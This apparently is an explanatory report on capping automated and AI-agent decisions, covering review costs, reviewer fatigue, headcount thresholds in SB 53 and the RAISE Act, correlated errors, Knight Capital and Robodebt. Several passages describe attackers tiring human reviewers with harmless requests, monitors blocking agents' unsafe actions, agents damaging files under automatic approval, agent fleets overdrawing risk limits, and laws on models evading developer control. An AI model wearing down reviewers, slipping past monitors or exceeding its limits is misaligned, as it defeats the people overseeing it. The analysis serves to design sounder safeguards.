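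The formula also leaves out the legitimate actions that reviewers reject. The table shows that they rejected 14% of these with the best display. If the retailer's reviewers did the same, then in 1,000 reviews with a 2% error rate they would catch about 15 mistakes and wrongly refuse about 139 good refunds. The number of wrong refusals would probably be lower in practice, because volunteers who see a bad action half the time have reason to be suspicious. But a reviewer who sees one bad refund in 50 may also become less alert and catch fewer mistakes.

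The volunteers made only 12 decisions each, so the experiment can't show what happens over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Over the same period, approval of human-written code in those projects fell. Approvals of the agents' code may have risen because the code improved, and the researchers had no direct measure of its quality. However, the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which suggests that at least some of them were checking less.

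*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of the 105, the actions went through on automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make the effect clear, for instance because it showed a command without listing the files it would change. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often reviewers catch mistakes.

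### When a lower limit catches fewer mistakes

The cost formula treats d, the share of mistakes reviewers catch, as fixed, but lowering the limit gives reviewers more work, and they may catch a smaller share. Suppose 60 refunds a day exceed $500, with an average value of $800. At a 2% error rate they contain $960 of mistakes a day, and reviewers who catch 80% save $768. The retailer then lowers the limit to $300, which adds 60 refunds a day averaging $400. The mistakes above the limit now come to $1,440 a day. If the extra work reduces d below 53%, the reviewers save less money than before, even though they review twice as many refunds.

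Turan simulated a stronger version of this effect with 125 actions by a coding agent. The reviewer was perfectly reliable for a set number of cases, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer could handle 50 cases before tiring, the best policy was to refer 72% of actions, which let 22% of the dangerous ones through. Referring every action let 39% through. Turan has not tested the assumed fatigue curve on people, so the simulation shows that more review can be worse, but not how many cases it would take for this to happen with a real employee.

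An attacker could also tire reviewers by sending many harmless requests before a harmful one. In Turan's simulation, 50 harmless requests gave the attacker a 40% chance of success against software that referred 88% of routine actions to them. The chance was zero against software that referred 26%, but it rose once the attacker sent more than about 100 harmless requests.

### Getting more from review

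A company can rely partly on human review and partly on the agent. The Singapore Consensus accepts that people can't approve every action and suggests reviewing actions in batches, using AI to help, and concentrating on actions that are risky or hard to reverse. Batch review could help with the lamps that came with the wrong plug, because a reviewer who sees 30 similar $45 refunds together is more likely to notice the pattern than one who sees them a week apart.

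Random sampling provides some review of decisions below the limit. The retailer might review every refund above $500 and a random 2% of the rest. Reviewing a $40 refund saves only $0.64 on average, so by the formula it isn't worth the $8 cost. But the retailer needs the sample to estimate how often the agent is wrong, and without an up-to-date error rate it can't tell whether $500 is still the right limit. Sampling won't prevent most individual mistakes, though, because 98% of the smaller refunds aren't reviewed.

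Software can take over some of the checking. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where an agent's files came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Letting the monitor block actions cut the rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, but slightly disrupted legitimate work. This kind of monitoring is better suited to rules that software can check, such as "send only summary totals", than to judgements about whether a customer is telling the truth.

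Yu and colleagues suggest keeping human reviewers alert by rotating them and having someone else check long runs of approvals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or change a proposal, and testing them with deliberately wrong proposals that the system blocks before they can do harm. These tests also let the retailer estimate d directly. If its reviewers catch 12 of 30 planted mistakes, d is about 40%, and reviews of refunds between $500 and $1,000 cost more than they save.

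## How are the people affected by one decision counted?

A refund request includes an amount but not a list of the people it affects. To enforce a headcount limit, a designer has to decide who counts as affected and what counts as one decision. Formal headcount limits are rare, so most methods for counting people come from risk assessments and laws about catastrophes.

### One rule or 400,000 letters

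Suppose a benefits agency tightens an eligibility rule, and its software then writes to 400,000 people to tell them that their payments will fall by $30 a month. The agency has made one decision affecting 400,000 people if the rule change counts as the decision, or 400,000 decisions affecting one person each if every letter counts as one. A limit of 1,000 people per decision would stop the rule change in the first case but allow all the letters in the second, although the same people would lose the same money. The limit would also allow the letters if the software sent them in batches of 900 and each batch counted as a decision.

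The count also depends on who wrote the rule. If an official wrote and approved it, the rule change is not an automated decision under the definition above. Only the letters are automated decisions, and each affects one person, so none would exceed a headcount limit. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients, had this structure.

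The letter is the right unit for appeals, because a person whose income the agency has miscounted needs someone to look at that one case. Similarly, European data protection law includes a test of whether a decision significantly affects an individual. The rule is the better unit for preventing widespread mistakes, because if the rule is wrong, every letter based on it is wrong.

A reasonable test is whether a single mistake would make all the outcomes wrong. By this test, the refund for the lamp with the wrong plug is one decision about all 3,000 buyers. The test is harder to apply to an AI agent, because a fault in the model could affect everything the agent does, which would make a year of refunds one decision.

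A workable compromise is to treat every change to a rule, template or setting as a separate decision. Before the change takes effect, the software can run the new rule on a copy of the records and count the people whose results would differ. Microsoft's directory software similarly counts deletions before exporting them.

### Who counts as affected?

Suppose an agency pays benefits to 2 million people, and a rule change reduces payments to 400,000 of them, 5% by mistake. Even if the rule change counts as a single decision, the number of people affected depends on what "affected" means. It could be the 2 million who receive the benefit, the 400,000 whose payments were reduced, or the 20,000 whose payments were reduced by mistake.

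| Who counts | Number |
|---|---|
| People whose cases the software rechecks | 2,000,000 |
| Everyone living in a household that loses money | 900,000 |
| People whose own payments fall | 400,000 |
| Households that lose money | 310,000 |
| People whose payments fall by mistake | 20,000 |

The agency can easily count the people whose own payments fall, because it has a list of them, but it may have no list of their children, who also have less to live on. Including indirect effects reflects the decision's impact more accurately, but the designer has to limit which ones count, because almost any decision will exceed the limit if landlords and local shops are included.

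Whether to count households or people depends on the harm. A couple who share their income suffer one loss when a payment falls, so counting the household makes sense. If the software accuses both of them of fraud, it has harmed two people.

A limit can also be a share of a group rather than a fixed number. A limit of 500 people is tiny for a national agency with 2 million recipients, but it would let a town council cut off all 400 people who receive a local grant. A limit of 5% would restrict the council to 20 people, but would let the national agency affect 100,000 at once. Using whichever limit is lower avoids both problems, although very small groups need a minimum, since 5% of ten people is less than one person.

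One of the most detailed methods is a proposal written for the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) asks a project team how many people its AI system would affect, directly or indirectly, over time and if the project grew as well as it could. The count covers the whole system rather than one decision. The retailer's agent makes about 730,000 refund decisions a year, so its team would probably give a figure in the hundreds of thousands, even though most of the decisions concern one customer each.

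The answer becomes part of a risk score:

risk = gravity + people score + likelihood

Leslie and colleagues score a risk by adding scores for the gravity of the harm, the number of people affected and the likelihood. Gravity runs from 1 for a minor harm to 4 for a catastrophic one, and likelihood from 1 to 4. The people score is 0.5 for up to 10,000 people, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million and 2 for more than that. They deliberately give the number of people less weight than the other two. If a harm is possible, which scores 2 for likelihood, a minor harm to 2 million people scores 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, a low risk, and a catastrophic harm to one person scores 4 + 0.5 + 2 = 6.5, a high risk. The people bands are too wide for a limit on single decisions, because one person and 10,000 people get the same score.

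The score is a first estimate. The team later asks the people affected whether the number was right and whether some groups are more exposed than others. Leslie and colleagues also separate potential impacts, which have not happened yet, from actual ones. The team should try to avoid or reduce potential impacts, while people who have already been harmed may need restoration or compensation. In the benefits example, 400,000 people could lose money wrongly and 20,000 do. A headcount limit has to use the 400,000 or a forecast of the 20,000, because nobody knows the number of mistakes until after the letters have gone out.

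The team must also consider cumulative effects, including those of similar systems elsewhere. For example, one company's customer-service chatbot may replace few workers, but many companies using similar chatbots could threaten jobs across the sector. Counting only the people affected by any one chatbot would miss most of those affected.

### Why a simple total is disputed

The usual way to measure harm to many people is to add up the harm to each. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) explain why this can give the wrong answer. They first measure harm to one person, roughly, as how far a decision leaves that person below a default level of well-being. The choice of default can change how many people count as harmed. The new rule harms 400,000 people if the default for a benefit recipient is last month's payment, but only the 20,000 whose payments fell by mistake if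 the default is the payment they are legally entitled to.

Summing harm across people counts each unit of harm equally, no matter who suffers it. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Under one policy the 1,000 are effectively a random selection, and under the other they all belong to one identifiable group, such as poor African Americans. The totals are equal, but most people would feel quite differently about the two policies.

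Their remedy is to list in advance the groups that a policy should not harm disproportionately. They add a penalty, α, to the total if the average harm in a listed group exceeds the population average by more than a set margin, β. In the example, the population average is 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.01. With a listed group of 5,000 members and a margin of 0.05, the penalty applies if all 1,000 victims belong to the group, because the group's average is then 0.2. If the victims are spread randomly across the population, about 50 belong to the group, its average is also about 0.01, and there is no penalty.

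If the penalty is large enough, a policy that spares every listed group always beats one that doesn't. If every available policy harms some listed group, they all carry the penalty and the comparison goes back to a simple sum. A group that nobody thought to list gets no protection. For example, the retailer could send a wrong cancellation to 40 customers, within its headcount limit of 50, without noticing that all 40 live on the same housing estate.

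The people affected are even harder to count when a decision only puts them at risk. If 5 million people each face a one-in-a-million chance of death, the expected number of deaths is five. A headcount limit of 50 would stop the decision if it applied to everyone exposed, but would allow it if it applied to expected deaths.

People's intuitions don't settle which count is right. The philosopher Alastair Norcross compares that small risk to 5 million people with one certain premature death and with 5 million moderate headaches. He argues that most people think the death is worse than any number of headaches. They also seem to think the headaches are worse than the small risk, since people will drive to a shop for painkillers. Yet if the small risk comes from a poisonous gas spreading over a city, they think it is worse than the single death, so their judgements rank the three outcomes in a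 circle.

Beckers and colleagues reply that people treat the familiar risk of driving as zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of the gas, so they are judging two different cases. This explains the judgements but doesn't make them a good guide to policy. Beckers and colleagues mention that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that more people died as a result.

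### Headcounts in official documents

New Zealand's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020) is a voluntary commitment by government agencies to use algorithms responsibly. An agency rates how likely an algorithm is to cause unintended harm and how large the impact would be. The impact is low if it is isolated and/or not serious, moderate if it reaches a "moderate amount of people" and/or is moderately severe, and high if it is widespread and/or serious. The Charter gives no figures for these levels. The overall rating determines whether the agency could, should or must apply the Charter's commitments, such as explaining how algorithms inform its decisions and giving people a way to challenge them.

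The "and/or" allows the same decision to fit two categories. Wrongly stopping one person's benefit is low impact because it is isolated, but high impact because it is serious. A $4 credit to 3,000 customers also fits both, since it is minor for each customer but widespread.

The unit being rated is also loosely defined. According to Stats NZ's *Finalising the work* (2020), a briefing from the national statistics agency, agencies rate "each algorithm, or group of algorithms". Some agencies asked for detailed definitions of the terms, but officials left the judgement to them and promised worked examples. An independent review, the New Zealand Government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021), found that most agencies considered the matrix simplistic. Some thought it was easy to game because agencies rate themselves, and some believed another agency had underestimated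 the risk of a key algorithm.

The Charter still applies, and the New Zealand Government lists 29 signatories. A later white paper, *Re-Engineering New Zealand Government Guidance for Trustworthy AI System Delivery*, argues that the Charter lacked specificity and enforcement. A toolkit for assessing algorithms has since added the missing detail, but no agency has published a completed assessment.

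Two American state laws do use figures. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* cover developers of the most powerful AI models. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

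- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The "single incident" condition again raises the question of what counts as one unit. Suppose a model acting alone runs the same scam on 10,000 companies and takes $150,000 from each. The $1.5 billion total exceeds the threshold if the whole scam is one incident, but if each theft is a separate incident, each is far below it. Neither law defines "incident" on its own, so a regulator or court might have to decide.

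The condition could also be read as applying only to property damage, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* reads it in its summary. Deaths in many separate incidents could then add up to more than 50. The wording better fits the reading in which the condition covers deaths too, because the three kinds of behaviour are part of the same phrase. If that phrase covered only property damage, a death would count whatever the model had done.

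These figures are part of a definition that determines what developers must assess and report, and they don't cap any decision. Neither law requires software to block an action that might injure 51 people, or to ask a person first. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of such risks from internal use of their models. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Some of these incidents have no minimum headcount. For example, a developer must report losing control of a model if even one person is injured as a result.

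While SB 53 and the RAISE bill were going through, both legislatures roughly halved the number of people in the threshold and left the sum of money unchanged. An earlier version of SB 53 covered risks of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports that the RAISE bill once had a threshold of 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

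### Can people and money share one scale?

A single scale would be convenient. The retailer could score each decision as

score = money paid + c × number of people affected

where c is a charge per person. If c is $10, a $40 refund to one customer scores $50, and a $4 credit to each of 3,000 customers scores $12,000 + $30,000 = $42,000. The software could then compare every decision with one cap. Supporters of a common scale can also argue that organisations trade people against money anyway, and that a stated figure is easier to criticise than a hidden one. Governments already put a money value on reducing the risk of death when they choose which roads to make safer.

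Choosing c is difficult. Ten dollars might be reasonable for a customer who receives a small credit, but not for one who loses access to an account. The retailer would need a different charge for each kind of effect, and those charges would largely determine the results. With any fixed charge, enough trivial effects will also outweigh one terrible effect, as in the headache example. Leslie and colleagues reject the idea for human rights, arguing that no quantified cost-benefit analysis can capture the risks. They do add together gravity, the number of people affected and likelihood, but they use the total to decide how much scrutiny a project needs, never to offset a harm with a benefit.

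The American laws avoid putting a price on a person by setting separate thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion in damage. An incident that injures 45 people and causes $900 million in damage meets neither threshold, because the laws don't combine the two harms. They therefore don't value a person at $20 million, although dividing $1 billion by 50 gives that figure, or at $10 million under the earlier threshold of 100 people. This meant legislators could lower the threshold from 100 people to 50 without having to argue that a person was now worth twice as much.

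Separate limits are probably the better choice for the retailer too, since it can explain and adjust each one without agreeing on how many dollars each affected person counts for. But with a cap of $500 per customer and a limit of 50 customers, one command could still pay out $25,000, so the retailer also needs a limit on the total for each command.

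## Why does a limit on each decision not limit the total?

A total loss depends on the size of each decision, the number of decisions and the time it takes to stop a fault, and a per-decision cap controls only the size. Suppose software can lose at most c on each decision, makes λ decisions a day, and runs for T days before someone notices a fault and stops it. It makes λ · T decisions in that time, so

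maximum loss = c · λ · T

The refund agent can pay out up to $500 per decision and makes 2,000 decisions a day, so a fault could cost $1 million a day, or $5 million if nobody notices it for five days.

The same calculation applies to trading firms, whose algorithms act much faster. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, gives an example in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). A faulty algorithm places 1,000 orders a second, averaging 300 shares at $20, or $6,000 per order. If the firm takes two minutes to detect the problem, the algorithm will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The firm could resell the shares, so it would lose only part of that sum. The retailer might also recover some mistaken refunds, so c · λ · T is an upper limit on the loss rather than a forecast.

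The retailer should set λ to the highest rate at which its software can make decisions. The agent makes 2,000 decisions on a normal day because about 2,000 customers ask for refunds, but a fault that made it process the same requests repeatedly could push that number much higher.

### Working backwards from a tolerable loss

A company can also start with the largest loss it could tolerate, L, and work out the cap:

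c = L / (λ · T)

If the retailer could tolerate a loss of $250,000 and would stop a fault within a day, the cap should be $250,000 / 2,000 = $125. But comparing the cost of a review with the loss it prevents gave a cap of $500.

The two methods give different results because the cost formula describes the average refund and the bound describes the worst day. The cost formula assumes that the agent is wrong 2% of the time and doesn't include the number of refunds, so it gives $500 whether the agent makes 20 decisions a day or 2 million. The bound assumes that every refund is wrong and at the cap.

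Lowering the cap to $125 would be an expensive way to limit the loss on the worst day. Reviewing a $125 refund costs $8 and saves $2 on average, and the retailer would pay for those reviews every day. It could instead keep the $500 cap and stop faults sooner. At a steady pace the agent makes 500 decisions in six hours, so stopping a fault within that time would also limit the loss to $250,000. A cumulative limit of $250,000 a day would do the same without relying on anyone to notice the fault, but it would also delay legitimate refunds once the agent reached it.

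If the agent's mistakes were unrelated, it would practically never get everything wrong in one day, and the retailer could ignore the bound. So the choice between the methods depends largely on whether mistakes happen together.

### Correlated errors

*Correlated errors* are mistakes that occur together because decisions share a cause, such as a model, a rule or a set of data. If the agent misreads the returns policy, for example, it will make the same mistake with every customer the policy covers.

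Suppose every refund is for $500 and the agent is wrong 2% of the time. It makes an average of 40 mistakes a day, which cost $20,000. If the mistakes are independent, the standard deviation of the daily loss, which measures how far it typically falls from the average, is about $3,130. The loss would be between $14,000 and $26,000 on roughly 95% of days. Now suppose the errors on any two refunds have a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the agent is always right on both or wrong on both. The average loss is still $20,000, but the standard deviation is about $31,500.

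The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

variance of the total = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of decisions, σ² is the variance of the loss from one decision, and ρ is the correlation between the losses from any two decisions. For a single $500 refund, σ² is 500² × 0.02 × 0.98 = 4,900. If the errors were independent, the variance for 2,000 refunds would be nσ² = 9.8 million, and the standard deviation would be about $3,130.

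The term in square brackets measures the effect of correlation. Each refund can go wrong together with any of the n − 1 others, so ρ is multiplied by 1,999. The term is 1 + 1,999 × 0.05, or about 101, and its square root multiplies the standard deviation by about ten.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, derive the same formula for AI agents that make yes-or-no decisions. They add up the variance of each decision and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far the two vary together. Many decisions form so many pairs that even a tiny correlation matters. With 2,000 refunds, a correlation of 0.0005 is enough to double the variance of the total.

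| Correlation between each pair of refunds | Average daily loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | $3,130 |
| 0.001 | $20,000 | $5,420 |
| 0.01 | $20,000 | $14,300 |
| 0.05 | $20,000 | $31,500 |
| 1 | $20,000 | $140,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 can mean some very bad days. Suppose the agent is wrong 1% of the time on ten days out of eleven, and 12% of the time on the eleventh, perhaps because someone has uploaded a faulty price list. The average error rate is still 2%, and the correlation is about 0.05. The retailer loses about $10,000 on each ordinary day and $120,000 on the bad one. If it tested the agent only on ordinary days, it would conclude that the error rate was half what it really is.

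With a correlation of 1, the agent gets every decision right on 49 days out of 50. On the remaining day, it gets every decision wrong and loses $1 million, the amount given by c · λ · T.

The 0.05 figure is only an assumption, but the retailer can check its own records for correlated errors. If errors were independent, there would be about 40 a day, and rarely fewer than 27 or more than 53. A day with 240 would point to a shared cause.

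Having a second copy of the agent check each refund would help little, because the two copies would probably make many of the same errors. If each copy were wrong 2% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only one refund in 2,500. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested whether failures are independent in an experiment with 18,000 tasks, in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the cases where at least one failed. With that much overlap, both copies of the refund agent would be wrong on about 1.9% of refunds, so the second copy would catch almost none of the first copy's errors. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing that model from a different company made no clear further difference.

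Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%.

### Are many small decisions safer than a few large ones?

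A defender of per-decision caps could appeal to the law of large numbers, which says that the average of many independent outcomes tends to settle near its expected value. On this view, forcing an agent to make many small decisions instead of a few large ones makes each loss smaller and the average loss more predictable.

Splitting the same total into smaller payments makes a very large loss much less likely if errors are independent, but it doesn't change the expected loss. Suppose a retailer pays out $1 million a day in refunds, either as 20 refunds of $50,000 or as 2,000 refunds of $500, and each has a 2% chance of being a mistake. The expected loss is $20,000 a day in both cases. With independent errors, the standard deviation is about $31,300 for the large refunds and $3,130 for the small ones.

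With a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation of the total is about $43,700 for the large refunds and $31,500 for the small ones. The small refunds are still safer, but they have lost most of their advantage. The total of 2,000 small refunds with this correlation varies about as much as the total of 20 large independent ones.

More decisions would hardly help. The number of independent decisions that would give an equally reliable average is

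effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For 2,000 refunds and a correlation of 0.05, this is about 19.8. The value never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 20, however large n becomes. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for the information a company can get by asking many AI agents to read the same evidence. If the agents share a model, adding more of them or varying their instructions cannot remove the errors they have in common.

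Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured this effect in trading decisions. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and looked at the part of each model's trades that the gap between the price and the true value did not explain. The variance of the average across N models is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of models, N, grows, but ρσ² stays the same. The variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 with any number of models, so diversifying could remove only about half of it.

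Correlated behaviour can help as well as harm, depending on whether the shared information is accurate. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset and replaced random traders with language models. When the models had accurate information, prices stayed closer to the true value as the models' share of the market grew. But when all the traders were language models and every one read commentary wrongly claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

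The law of large numbers makes the total loss more predictable when mistakes have separate causes, such as individual customers who lie or send blurred photographs. It fails to do so when mistakes come from a shared instruction, price list or model. Even when errors are independent, the predictable loss can be large. If a retailer's agent made 20,000 refunds a day of $500 each, with a 2% error rate, the retailer could be quite confident of losing about $200,000 a day. Predicting the total also depends on keeping the number of decisions under control, which did not happen at Knight Capital.

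### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through millions of small trades that its software made in about 45 minutes. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Knight's order router took each customer's order, known as a parent order, and sent smaller child orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold enough shares. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg.

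In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code, which reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight didn't require anyone to check the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had the counting step that would have stopped it.

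The router turned 212 small parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, at a rate of about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and a short position of about $3.15 billion in another 74. The loss averaged roughly $115 per trade, well below even the refund agent's $500 cap. Citigroup's 2022 error, by contrast, was a single basket of orders that was far too large.

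Knight had some controls and warnings, but none of them stopped the router.

| What Knight had | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|
| A limit on the price of each parent order, 9.5% from the best market price | It did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unmatched trades collected | Knight had not connected it to an automatic stop |
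| A screen that showed the firm's positions | It relied on people watching, sent no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |
| 97 automatic emails before the market opened, mentioning a Power Peg error | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |

The router also had no adequate check that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Such a check could have caught the fault quickly, since 212 orders had gone in and millions were coming out. Knight also had no firm-wide limit on its capital at risk that would automatically block new orders.

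Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but Knight had no procedures for when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Each minute of delay cost about $10 million on average. T in the formula c · λ · T therefore has to include the time it takes to stop the system, which a company that has never practised stopping it will probably underestimate.

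Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to produce live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the systems involved but did not consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

### What the market access rule requires

Knight was already subject to a rule that requires limits on both single orders and totals. Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, applies to US brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) sets out two financial controls that they must have:

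- an aggregate control, which rejects orders that would take a customer or the firm itself over a pre-set credit or capital threshold
- a control on erroneous orders, which rejects orders that exceed suitable price or size limits "on an order-by-order basis or over a short period of time", or that look like duplicates.

The SEC found that Knight had broken both requirements. It had not connected its capital thresholds to the software that sent orders, and it had no adequate check for erroneous orders at the point where the router sent them to the market. Knight's child orders would have passed a limit on the size of each order, so the rule's references to short periods and duplicates matter. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

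The rule lets firms choose thresholds that suit their business and customers, but requires the checks to be automatic and to happen before an order reaches the market. The SEC decided that firms should count orders towards the aggregate threshold as they enter them, rather than counting only completed trades as some firms wanted, because a fast system can build up a large exposure before the trades are complete. Firms may count an order at less than its full value if a reasonable model shows that it probably won't go through. Just as firms count orders on entry, the retailer should count a refund towards its daily limit when the agent issues it, not when the bank pays it two days later.

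The SEC also explained how a firm could enforce an aggregate limit without a shared running total. If a customer has a $1 million credit limit and trades on five exchanges, the broker can set a limit of $200,000 on each. The broker can't then use credit left on one exchange to raise the limit on another. The retailer could similarly divide its $40,000 daily limit among four copies of the agent, giving each $10,000. One copy might then run out of money while the others had plenty left.

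### Across firms and on one person

Knight's loss added up over time, as one system repeated the same mistake until someone stopped it. Small effects can also add up across several agents or firms, or on one person.

When several agents act at once, each can stay within its own limit while the total exceeds what the company can afford. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) simulated a fleet of purchasing agents in which every purchase passed its local checks, yet the fleet overdrew its risk limit by 2.4 times on average.

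Agents can make the same choice without communicating. Mori and Johnson ran experiments in which three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for only one or two of them. Larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller models in 53.8%. If four agents sharing two places had each decided by coin flip, they would have overloaded the resource 31.25% of the time. The runs also differed in other ways, so the experiments can't establish that larger models are worse. But they illustrate how agents that see the same history and reason alike can all act at once.

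No company can see the total across firms, and using different AI providers only partly solves the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, but more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Ross and colleagues also found that pairs of more capable models traded more similarly, while sharing a provider made no significant difference.

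This is a particular problem for insurers, which can cover many customers only if most of them don't make claims at the same time. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* warns that companies with no other connection may share models, cloud services and agent software, so one failure could lead to thousands of claims at once. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen suggesting that losses can spread even between firms with different providers. Some insurers have responded by withdrawing cover. *Agentic AI and the law* (Artzt and deVadoss) reports that the standard general liability policy in most of the United States has let insurers exclude generative AI since January 2026, and that most large insurers have adopted that exclusion or a broader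 one.

Effects can also build up on one person. Even with an approval threshold of $200 on refusals, the agent could wrongly refuse one customer five $90 refunds, leaving that customer $450 worse off without any employee seeing the case. The retailer could prevent this by adding up each customer's refusals, but it can't include refusals from other shops.

Kim and colleagues simulated this problem in hiring, with up to 20 firms ranking applicants for the same job and each interviewing the top quarter. If all 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job.

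Similar decisions can also benefit some applicants. In another simulation, each applicant could take only one job and each firm could hire only one person. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who found jobs tended to get ones they liked better, because the same few people received many offers and could choose among them. Applicants whom every firm rejected did not benefit. Limiting the number of people each decision may affect wouldn't help them, because each rejection affects only one person.

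## What happens when small decisions reach very many people?

Knight Capital's fault lasted only 45 minutes, partly because the firm was losing its own money and its staff could see large positions building up. A fault can last for years when outsiders bear the losses and each loss is small to the organisation that causes it. Two well-documented cases are an Australian government debt scheme and an American health insurer's system for refusing claims.

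### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, a scheme popularly known as Robodebt demanded repayments from Australians who had received social security benefits. Beach (2026) describes how it produced debts in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved compensation for the victims. The government took a person's income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the period it covered, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the two didn't match, the person had to explain why. The government raised a debt against anyone who didn't supply enough information, and could collect it from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

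Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so averaging a year's income is reliable only when pay is steady. Suppose a woman earns A$1,400 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her A$18,200 for the year averages A$700 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, she would wrongly appear to have been overpaid A$300 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and she would be billed for A$3,900 that she does not owe.

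The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. Officials had rarely used averaging before the scheme. When they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other information that supported the result, according to the Commission's findings as quoted by LSJ, an Australian legal magazine.

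Staff had also checked each case, which kept the number of reviews to about 20,000 a year, according to the Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). In September 2016 the government moved the process to an online platform and left recipients to find the evidence themselves. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews before 2017, 681,292 in a programme that began in early 2017, and 247,459 in another that began in October 2018. At the old rate, those 1.15 million reviews would have taken about 57 years. Automation removed the unintended cumulative limit that the shortage of staff had imposed.

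According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,070 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

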